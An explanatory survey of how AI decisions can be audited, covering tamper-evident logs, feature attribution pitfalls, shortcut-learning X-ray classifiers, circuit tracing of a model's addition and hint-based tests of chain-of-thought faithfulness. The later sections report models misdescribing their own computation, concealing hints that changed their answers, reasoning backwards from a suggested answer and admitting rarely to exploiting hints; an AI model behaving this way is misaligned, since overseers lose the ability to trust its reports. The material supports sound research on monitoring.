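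Level 2 adds a hash chain, in which every entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose someone edits entry 40 to turn a refusal into an approval. The hash of entry 40 no longer matches the copy in entry 41. The forger can recalculate entry 41, but that breaks the link to entry 42, so they have to recalculate every entry to the end of the log.

But someone who controls the whole log can recalculate the rest of the chain. At level 3 the entries also carry digital signatures, which a forger can't produce without the signing key. If the company holds the key, it could still rewrite and re-sign the log. It can rule this out by regularly publishing the latest hash somewhere beyond its control. Kroll and colleagues suggest publishing the lottery's commitments in a newspaper or the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and a log could use the same method.

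These methods show that nobody has changed an entry since the company signed it or published its hash, but not that the entry was true when the agent wrote it or that the agent logged everything it did. It is therefore better for a separate program to make the record. Nian and colleagues tested one called Aegis, which sits between an agent and its tools, checks each call against the rules before it goes through, and writes a signed, hash-chained entry. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible next to the seconds a model often takes to respond, so speed is a poor reason not to keep such a log. However, Aegis doesn't record the full chain of who delegated what to whom.

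### When the logs are missing

Logs often go missing for ordinary reasons. Somebody pastes an agent's answer into a report without the log, or three suppliers each hold a third of the record. Nian and colleagues tested whether an auditor could work out which agent wrote which part of a text without the log. Their method slightly shifts each agent's word choices according to a secret key, much as a watermark does. An auditor with the keys can then look for each agent's pattern in the finished text.

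With four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87 per cent of tokens to the right agent and recovered most of the order in which the agents had contributed. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, accuracy fell to between 21 and 25 per cent. The alternatives scored 4 per cent at most, but the method's accuracy in this test is still far too low to justify blaming a particular agent or its supplier.

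The method also works only if the agents were already using their keys when they wrote the text, so a company that didn't set this up in advance can't apply it later. It can't show whether a human approved a payment or whether someone altered a surviving log. Nian and colleagues developed all the tools they tested, and they have not yet used them in a complete audit of a deployed system.

### Can a good procedure stand in for understanding?

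*The fallacy of inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) argues that no computer system is wholly inscrutable. Kroll, who also led the work on the visa lottery, notes that people build a system for a purpose, choose one design over others and decide that it works well enough to use. An auditor can ask them what the requirements were, which alternatives they rejected and how they tested the result. Outsiders can also compare the system's inputs with its outcomes, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. If the company has no answers, Kroll blames the company, not the technology, and calls its conduct malpractice.

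On this view, explaining how a system works is often unnecessary and can mislead people. A system may attach a plausible explanation to a wrong answer, and people already tend to trust answers that come from a machine. Kroll imagines a credit model that has learned to favour well-dressed borrowers because people with higher incomes tend to dress better. A reviewer can reject the model without following the arithmetic, since clothes don't make anyone creditworthy and a borrower could buy a suit to improve their chances.

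Kroll also considers reproducibility a choice, because engineers can build any system, even a random one, to repeat its results. Deterministic serving has since supported this claim for language models that a company runs itself. A bank that rents a model can't make the provider serve it deterministically, but the bank chose to rent, which is a good reason to hold it responsible when it can't reconstruct a refusal.

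The argument works less well when the auditor wants to know why the model refused an application. The reviewer can reject the model that favors well-dressed borrowers only after learning that it relies on clothing. That is easy to find out if clothing is one of five listed inputs. But a language model that reads the whole application might respond to the applicant's spelling or choice of words, which no design document would mention. Kroll concedes that learned systems are generally hard to understand mechanically, but says that using one is also a choice. This establishes who is to blame, but the auditor still doesn't know what the model will do with the next application.

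Kroll and colleagues already accepted part of this objection in their work on the lottery. They write that a consistent procedure doesn't guarantee a good policy, and that a learning system's source code shows how it learned but not the rule it learned. In a reply to that work, *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) adds that bias often has causes in society rather than in the code, so technical tools can't guarantee its absence. A bank could commit to its model in advance, log every step and prove that each refusal came from the approved system, even though the model marked down applicants from districts where banks had refused everybody for decades.

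Comparing refusal rates across districts would probably reveal that bias, and Kroll recommends checks of this kind. Such checks are much less likely to catch a fault that affects one application in ten thousand. An engineer who read the code for the 2011 visa lottery could have seen that it never shuffled, before anyone had lost a place. The bank's auditor can't spot a fault in advance this way by reading a language model's weights.

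## An X-ray classifier that read the wrong clues

An auditor can rarely find a neural network's faults by reading its weights, but can investigate which parts of an input affected the output. Feature attribution methods do this by scoring how much each part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or an applicant's income, contributed to the output. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used these methods in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* and found that networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied heavily on text markers, image edges and the patient's position in the image.

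### Good results at home, poor results elsewhere

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on X-rays very accurately. Many of the groups had taken all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another. A network could therefore get the right answer by using any systematic difference between the collections, such as the style of lettering, to recognise where an image came from.

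The groups had mostly published instructions for building their networks, not the networks themselves. As DeGrave explains in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, randomness in training means that one set of instructions can produce a whole range of models. The researchers therefore trained hundreds of their own, using a typical design and small variations on it. They drew on two datasets, which had these sizes before they removed unsuitable views:

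| | COVID-negative X-rays | COVID-positive X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 112,120 from one American hospital | 408 from scientific papers and websites |
| Dataset II | 96,270 from one hospital in Valencia, Spain | 1,596 from several hospitals in the same region |

Networks trained on Dataset I did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. Networks trained on Dataset II also did well on images like their own and badly on those from Dataset I, although the researchers had expected Dataset II to be safer to train on because all its images came from one region.

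DeGrave and colleagues checked two other explanations. One was the complexity of the network, since complex networks may be more prone to learning shortcuts, but simpler models had the same problem. The other was that the two datasets defined a positive case differently. Images in scientific papers probably show visible signs of disease, whereas a patient in Dataset II might have had only a positive laboratory test. The gap remained when they counted only the patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

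### Markers, arrows and shoulders

The poor results on outside images showed that something was wrong but not what was causing it, so the researchers made heat maps (saliency maps). Some highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows added for publication, the corners of the image, or the diaphragm. Radiologists don't routinely look at the corners or the diaphragm for signs of COVID-19.

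A heat map only suggests a cause, so DeGrave and colleagues tested the suggested cause by experiment. They swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image, dividing them by about 280. When the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, only four produced a larger rise and none produced a larger fall. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

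Before editing any images by hand, the researchers trained another kind of network to turn negative images into convincing positive ones and positive images into negative ones. It changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, so the images did contain real signs of disease. But it also added or removed markers and altered the borders. The original classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class, which suggests that they had been using many of the features the network had changed.

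Testing at another hospital would not expose every such shortcut. If men are more likely than women to have COVID-19 in both datasets, for example, a network can gain accuracy in both by recognising the patient's sex. Networks could recognise sex in images from new hospitals, so some of the performance that remained there may also have come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the original performance came from real signs of disease.

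Checking whether the classifier repeated its answers would not have exposed the shortcuts either. Attribution helped because the researchers examined many images and followed up on what they saw. In an account by their University of Washington department, the Allen School (2021), Janizek warns that a system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays. DeGrave thought such models were rarely or never used clinically, but at least one had reached several hospitals, perhaps only for research.

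### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution methods. SHAP applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a score of 100, based on income (A) and savings (B). With neither fact, the model's output is 0. With income alone it is 40, and with savings alone it is 20. The two facts are worth more together than separately, so their shares depend on which one the model learns first:

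- Income first: income adds 40, then savings adds 60.
- Savings first: savings adds 20, then income adds 80.

The Shapley value is the average over both orders. Income gets (40 + 80) / 2 = 60 and savings gets (60 + 20) / 2 = 40. With M features, the share of feature i is:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only those features. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

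Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of shares, only this one has all three of the following properties. The shares and the starting value add up to the output. A missing feature gets a share of zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination of features, its share does not fall.

In practice, most models can't leave income blank, so the software has to fill in a substitute value. The choice of substitute, or baseline, changes the shares. The figures above might come from comparing the applicant with somebody who has no income or savings. A comparison with the average applicant could look like this:

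| What the model has | Output with an applicant who has nothing as baseline | Output with the average applicant as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 0 | 50 |
| Income only | 40 | 60 |
| Savings only | 20 | 80 |
| Both facts | 100 | 100 |
| **Income's share** | **60** | **15** |
| **Savings' share** | **40** | **35** |

The applicant's income is close to the average but their savings are well above it, so savings now matter more. The first column explains why the applicant scored 100 rather than 0, and the second explains why they scored 100 rather than 50. Both are correct, so an auditor can't interpret the shares without knowing the baseline.

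SHAP software usually takes its substitute values from a sample of other people's records, called the background data. Treating the features as independent can create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The explanation then depends partly on how the model responds to people who can't exist. Exact calculation also takes too long when there are many features. With 20 features, the formula has 524,288 sets for each one, so the software normally tries only a sample of them.

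### LIME and gradient heat maps

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, relies on the fact that a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. A model may be too complex to describe as a whole, but a simple weighted sum may imitate it well for inputs close to the one in question. To explain how a model classified an email, LIME goes through these steps:

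1. It makes thousands of copies of the email and deletes a random selection of words from each.
2. It runs the model on every copy.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. It finds the weighted sum of a few words that best matches the model's outputs on these copies.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

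Σ_z π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, z is an altered copy, π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as using too many words. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "atheism". It classified 94 per cent of test messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. Like the X-ray networks, the classifier had learned a quirk of its dataset.

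A weighted sum can't imitate every model, even locally. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia photographs as "retro". The colour covers the whole picture, so the presence or absence of particular patches does not explain the decision.

Gradient heat maps measure how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. They can miss a pixel that matters. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as a pixel brightens from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. If the pixel's brightness is 0.9, a small change does nothing and the gradient is zero, although blacking out the pixel would remove the whole score. A method called Integrated Gradients deals with this by following the change from a baseline image to the real one:

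attribution = (pixel − baseline) × average gradient along the path

With a black baseline, the pixel gets full credit, 0.9 × (1 / 0.9) = 1. The X-ray study used an extension of this method that averages over many baselines, which were COVID-negative images from the training data.

### Do the maps depend on the network?

Attribution is useful to an auditor only if it is faithful, meaning it describes what the system actually computed. This is hard to test because nobody has the correct explanation to compare it with. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found a way to rule out some bad methods. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and made a new heat map each time. A map that describes what the network learned should change when those weights are replaced.

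Plain gradient maps changed, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which traces an output back to the last image-processing layer. But maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant of the gradient method, hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture without any training.

A second check used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues explain the reasoning with medical scans. If a map stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't have explained how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

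Integrated Gradients had mixed results. After several layers were randomized, its map of a bird still looked like a bird, but it no longer matched the original map in which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it. The X-ray study used a related method, and a map of a chest may look plausible simply because it shows the outline of a chest. The marker swap is therefore better evidence than any of the maps.

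*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, argues that the result of the random-weight check depends on the task. Its test used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked different from those for a random network. Failing the original check therefore doesn't prove that a method is useless for every task. Passing doesn't prove that a map is faithful either, because passing shows only that the map depends on the weights.

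### When the methods disagree

An auditor who checks an explanation with a second method may get a conflicting one. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

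The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on several models and kinds of data. For news articles, they compared the 11 words each method ranked highest. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of these words. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods ranked patches or single pixels. LIME and SHAP, which both ranked patches, had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and another gradient method, which ranked single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

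Some disagreement between the methods is legitimate because they measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while a Shapley value compares the input with a baseline. But a refused applicant who receives only one list of reasons would not know that another method gives a different list. The data scientists also had no good way to choose between methods. In 86 per cent of responses to a follow-up survey, they described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they did not know what to do.

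### Explanations that fail a same-answer test

An explanation can also change when the same method runs twice on the same model and input. LIME randomly deletes words or alters numbers in copies of the input, so each run fits its weighted sum to different copies. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) used LIME to explain one prediction of a breast-cancer model 100 times. Each run listed the five most important of 30 features, and only three features appeared on every list.

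The researchers measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of five that share three features score 3/7, or 0.43. The table shows average overlaps over 20 runs for the breast-cancer prediction and for a network's prediction of whether a hospital patient would develop sepsis. S-LIME is the researchers' improved version of LIME, which keeps adding altered copies until the order of the leading features is statistically clear or it reaches a limit.

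| Length of list | Breast cancer, LIME | Breast cancer, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

LIME did much worse on the sepsis network, which had 600 inputs (25 measurements at 24 times). A doctor who ran LIME twice would usually have seen two different main reasons for the same prediction. According to *Green LIME* (2025), a feature may even count for an outcome in one run and against it in the next.

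Setting a seed makes LIME give the same explanation every time, but it hides from the user that another seed would have produced a different one. Taking more samples is better because it reduces the variation between seeds.

SHAP has the same weakness if it samples its background data. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant whom a model confidently rejects. In one run, the three main reasons are the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length. In another, they are savings, current account status and credit history. The applicant would not know whether to ask for a smaller loan or save more money to improve their chances.

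The researchers ran SHAP five times on each prediction, with 100 background records per run. For one neural network trained on a large credit dataset, the leading feature differed in 42.9 per cent of comparisons between runs. On two smaller datasets, the most important feature overall stayed first about 96 to 97 per cent of the time. The features' numerical shares often changed very little, but a small change can reorder features with similar shares. A vendor who measured only the size of the changes could therefore report stable explanations even when the order changed.

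Hwang and colleagues also tried summarising the background data as a few typical records. This made the explanations much more repeatable, but on the large credit dataset the top three features often differed from those SHAP gave with the full background data.

### Newer tests of faithfulness

LIME software reports a fit score, an apparent measure of faithfulness, for how well its weighted sum matches the model near the input. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of converting a number, such as an exact age, into a category, such as an age band. LIME's attributions changed but its fit score stayed almost constant, so a user could not have detected the change from the score.

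*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's results for features inside a language model with the measured effects of altering those features. Across 116 features, the correlation between SHAP's importance scores and the measured effects was only 0.26 to 0.28. SHAP did not reliably indicate whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

Measures of faithfulness may also rank the same pair of explanations differently, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). An auditor should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results and explain the choice. The checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls for at least one check with random weights or labels, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, as well as any known weaknesses that may apply.

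These results make it harder to satisfy draft Annex 22, which suggests SHAP, LIME or heat maps. A factory could produce a heat map for every test vial and still not know whether the maps were faithful. It would learn more by editing the photographs, for example by removing the smudge on the conveyor belt, and checking whether the network's decision changed. People can also deliberately make attributions misleading, so an auditor should not rely on explanations that only the vendor has produced.

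### Do explanations help people?

Even a faithful explanation is of little use if it doesn't help people make better judgments. In experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues, people without machine learning expertise used LIME to pick which of two classifiers would work better on new data. They also greatly improved a poor text classifier by using the explanations to choose words to exclude.

The evidence is less encouraging for a different task, catching a model's individual mistakes. Krishna and colleagues cite experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at noticing and correcting errors. They also cite Kaur and colleagues, who found that data scientists did not understand common explanation tools well and could not use them effectively to find faults in models.

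These findings are compatible because someone who sees "Posting" at the top of many explanations can conclude that a classifier has learned the wrong thing, while a doctor who sees one heat map beside one X-ray has much less to go on. Even if the map highlights the lungs, the diagnosis may be wrong, and the map may make the doctor too confident in it. A hospital that wants to use heat maps this way should first test whether they help its doctors catch more errors.

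### Models that need no separate explanation

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. Her main argument, as Zhou and colleagues summarise it, is that an explanation added afterwards may not match what the original model computes. An interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or points, avoids this problem. Marx and colleagues built point systems of this kind to predict new arrests, and a defendant can add up the points and check the total. Lundberg and Lee agree that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

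Lundberg and Lee write that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, and lower accuracy is the usual objection to simple models. Rudin replies that the difference is often small or absent when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as age and number of past offences. Test scores can also exaggerate the advantage of a complex model. The X-ray networks scored well on familiar sources largely because of shortcuts, and in one of Ribeiro and colleagues' comparisons, the text classifier with the higher test score was much worse. Anyone comparing a simple model with a complex one should therefore use data from a new source.

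Images and language are harder to handle with a simple list of points. The same pixel position may show a rib in one X-ray and lung tissue in the next, so a list of points for each pixel would explain nothing. When DeGrave and colleagues built a simple weighted sum for comparison, they first had to use a neural network to turn each X-ray into 1,024 more abstract features. Those features were not simple, and the sum did no better in new hospitals. In language, a list of points for each word would miss the difference between "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

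For a loan decision based on a dozen facts, it is reasonable to use an interpretable model unless the developer shows that a complex one is meaningfully more accurate. A hospital that wants software to read X-rays can seldom choose an interpretable model, but it can test the network on images from elsewhere, use attribution to look for suspicious clues, and edit the images to see whether those clues change the diagnosis.

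## A language model adds 36 and 59 and misdescribes how

Methods such as SHAP and LIME score the parts of an input, but they don't describe the steps between the input and the output. A language model will describe its steps when asked. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared one such description with the model's internal computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the model had used a different one.

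### Two paths to 95

The model splits the calculation into two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a result "near 92". The other works out only the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

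The model's description is partly right, because it does combine the 6 and the 9. But the researchers found no carrying, and the tens digit of 95 comes from the estimate. They also traced how the model reached 95 in the conversation where they had asked for the explanation, and found the same parts active, so it had not switched to the school method there.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, and it learned to do sums through many small adjustments to its weights. These processes are separate, so the explanation need not match the calculation. An auditor would have trouble noticing the mismatch, because the answer is right and the explanation describes a valid way to add.

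### How the researchers traced the sum

A network's basic units are its neurons, each of which computes one number from the numbers it receives. Single neurons are hard to label because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a way around this:

1. They train a second, more readable network to imitate the neurons. Its units are called features (here these are parts of the network, not parts of the input). For Claude 3.5 Haiku there were 30 million of them. Training minimises the sum of two quantities, the imitation error and a penalty for having many features active at once. Only about a hundred features are active at each token.
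2. They label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For addition, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active.
3. They draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active features influenced one another and the next token.
4. They remove the least influential features and group similar ones by hand. Removing them typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour that the graph explained.
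5. They change features in the original model and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

The strength of a link in the graph is a simple product:

influence of feature s on feature t = activation of s × weight of the connection from s to t

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" has an activation of 3 and connects to the feature for "the sum ends in 5" with a weight of 0.5. Its influence on that feature is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If a general feature for "this is arithmetic" adds 0.2, the total is 1.7, and the "ends in 5" feature becomes active if this total exceeds its threshold.

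The fifth step matters most because the graph describes the imitation, and the original might work differently. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which is 39 + 59, as if both numbers ended in 9. This result alone would also fit the school method. Suppressing the last-digit path left the estimate of about 92 mostly intact, which is better evidence against carrying, because carrying would make the tens depend on the ones. The last-digit path also kept working when they suppressed the estimate. The account still has gaps. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should give 36 + 56, or 92, but the model answered 91.

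Other interventions gave cleaner results. The model correctly completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin", but when Lindsey and colleagues replaced its features for Texas with those for California, it wrote "Sacramento". They also found the "6 and 9" feature active in an academic citation, where the model had to supply the year of volume 36 of a journal that began around 1960. Replacing that feature with the one for "9 and 9" changed the year from 1995 to 1998. The model's own account of carrying the 1 doesn't reveal that it uses the same feature for sums and citations.

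### What the tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they took their published examples from those successes. In a test on a smaller model, the best replacement network predicted the same next token as the original only half the time, although the test left out the easiest tokens. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the replacement match the original, but nobody can interpret these terms. They also copy the original's attention patterns unchanged, so a graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why.

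A trained researcher usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph when the method works, and longer to test the result. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates a few hours, even for prompts of tens of words. Each graph covers one output token, so at one to two hours per graph, a 1,000-token reply would take six months to a year of full-time work. Most tokens aren't worth graphing, but an auditor may not know in advance which ones are.

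For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on the method as a safety check. It might well miss a dangerous computation, so finding none is only modestly reassuring.

### Does written reasoning admit what changed the answer?

Haiku explained its sum after it had answered. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, and that text can help produce the answer. Willison (2026) had Qwen 3.8 27B, a downloadable model, add numbers of up to 13 digits and write the answer in words. It was right in 24 per cent of 5,070 attempts without written reasoning and in 167 of 169 with it. In its written reasoning, the model added the digits from right to left and carried the 1. These steps plausibly describe how it got the answer, because it was seldom right without them.

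Written reasoning can still mislead readers about how a model reached its answer. Anthropic describes a Claude model that wrote that it had calculated the cosine of a large number, although tracing found no evidence of a calculation. When the user suggested an answer, the model sometimes produced its steps by working backwards from that answer.

Researchers can test for this without looking inside the model by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they take it that the hint influenced it and check whether its reasoning admits this:

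disclosure rate = switched answers whose reasoning admits the hint / all switched answers

Chen, Benton and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. It also reports that when training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they admitted doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

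In March 2026 Young repeated the test on 12 downloadable models, using 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended heavily on the hint. The table leaves out a sixth hint, which moved the target answer to first place and rarely had an effect.

| What the hint told the model | Answers that switched | Disclosure rate |
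|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question give this as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models disclosed using a stolen answer key more often than they disclosed agreeing with a professor. In an audit of a medical assistant, for example, undisclosed agreement is more worrying, because patients and doctors often mention other people's opinions.

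These rates are less exact than they look. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent here, against 39 in the earlier test. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the hosted model may have changed, and that the new judge accepted a broader range of admissions. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, gave Qwen3.5-27B 68.3 per cent, while a second method, which started by searching for phrases such as "the professor believes", gave it 98.9 per cent. A model can mention the professor and then present its conclusion as independent.

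Young also ran each question only once with each hint, and a model's answer may change by chance. If it changes to the hinted answer this way, the test counts honest reasoning as concealment. One hint produced only 186 switches in 5,976 runs, so chance probably explains few of the switches overall, though it could explain a noticeable share of the 650 in the first row. Running the unhinted question several times would show how often answers change by chance.

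A person who reads only the final answer learns much less than one who also reads the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. An auditor therefore needs access to both.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that a model's reasoning can be unfaithful even without artificial, planted hints. One sign is that the model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, such as whether A is bigger than B and whether B is bigger than A, and justifies it differently each time.

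Some newer results are more favourable. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own classification of it would change, then tested the edited text. Each doubling of a model's size went with a rise of 12 percentage points in the success rate. Young found almost no link between size and disclosure, but predicting one's own answer and admitting an influence are different abilities. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much an explanation helps a second model predict the first one's answers to similar questions:

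gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

By this measure, models' explanations of themselves help. But an explanation can predict answers well and still misdescribe the computation. For example, Haiku's explanation that it carries the 1 predicts every sum the model gets right, even though it doesn't add that way.

Little is known about how the newest commercial models would do. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026) reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some, in different forms, and Google DeepMind does not publish them systematically in its safety reports. Besides tests that use hints, a full set would include tests that cut or alter the reasoning to see whether the answer depends on it, and tests that reword the reasoning to check for hidden codes.

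If a model writes that it followed the professor, an auditor can treat that as useful evidence that it did. But the model may have followed him even if its written reasoning doesn't mention him.

### Why learned networks are hard to explain

An engineer who writes a program usually gives each part one job and a name. Training rewards a network for good predictions, and a tidy layout brings no extra reward. Researchers think networks also have a reason to be untidy, because they represent more concepts than they have neurons. They can fit them in by giving each concept a pattern across several neurons, an arrangement called superposition. Here is a toy version with three concepts and two internal values:

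| Concept | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| France | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If only one concept is present, the two values together identify it. But a first value of −0.5 could mean Tuesday or France, so nobody can label the first value on its own. If two concepts are present, their patterns add together, and the sum may look like something else.

The replacement features reduce this overlap but don't remove it. Ameisen and colleagues kept one feature in their account of Michael Jordan even though it responded more strongly to the word "synergy". A readable feature can also have several roles, as the "6 and 9" feature does in sums and citations. A researcher would have to find all of a feature's roles to describe it completely.

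Networks also do the same job in several ways at once. In the Dallas example, the model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but it also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin. An explanation that mentions only the first route is true but incomplete.

The most serious difficulty is length, because the full graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt. Lindsey and colleagues write that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the mechanisms faithfully. They shorten it until a person can follow it, and every cut removes something the model did. Better tools may not solve this, because some of what a network does may have no short description.

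### Networks that OpenAI trained to be readable

Developers can train a network that is less tangled from the start instead of untangling a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small language models that complete Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections for a researcher to follow.

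The researchers then tested the models on 20 simple tasks. For each one, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. With only this circuit running, the model still did the task almost perfectly. When the researchers removed the parts in such circuits and kept the rest of the network, performance fell sharply.

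A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over the text so far. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close a long enough list with one bracket when it needed two, and it did. An extra opening bracket in a comment before the list caused the opposite error. Long lists also caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than a plausible diagram, because the researchers used the explanation to predict mistakes they had not yet seen.

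The researchers chose the three circuits they studied closely because these looked simple, and each took about a day of work. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, so the researchers conclude that nobody will be able to build a leading model this way. They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translators between the two. Changing the type of quotation mark in the sparse model changed what the ordinary one wrote, but a similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

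Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, splits a trained model's weights into simpler pieces. It has done this for a language model with 67 million weights and used the pieces to edit the model's behaviour without further training. That model is much smaller than today's leading models, but the method doesn't require training a sparse model first.

### AI systems that read other networks

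AI systems could produce explanations that would take a researcher a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes an automated process that writes a short explanation for a single weight and then tests it. The process worked for a large share of the weights in sparse models, but not in ordinary ones.

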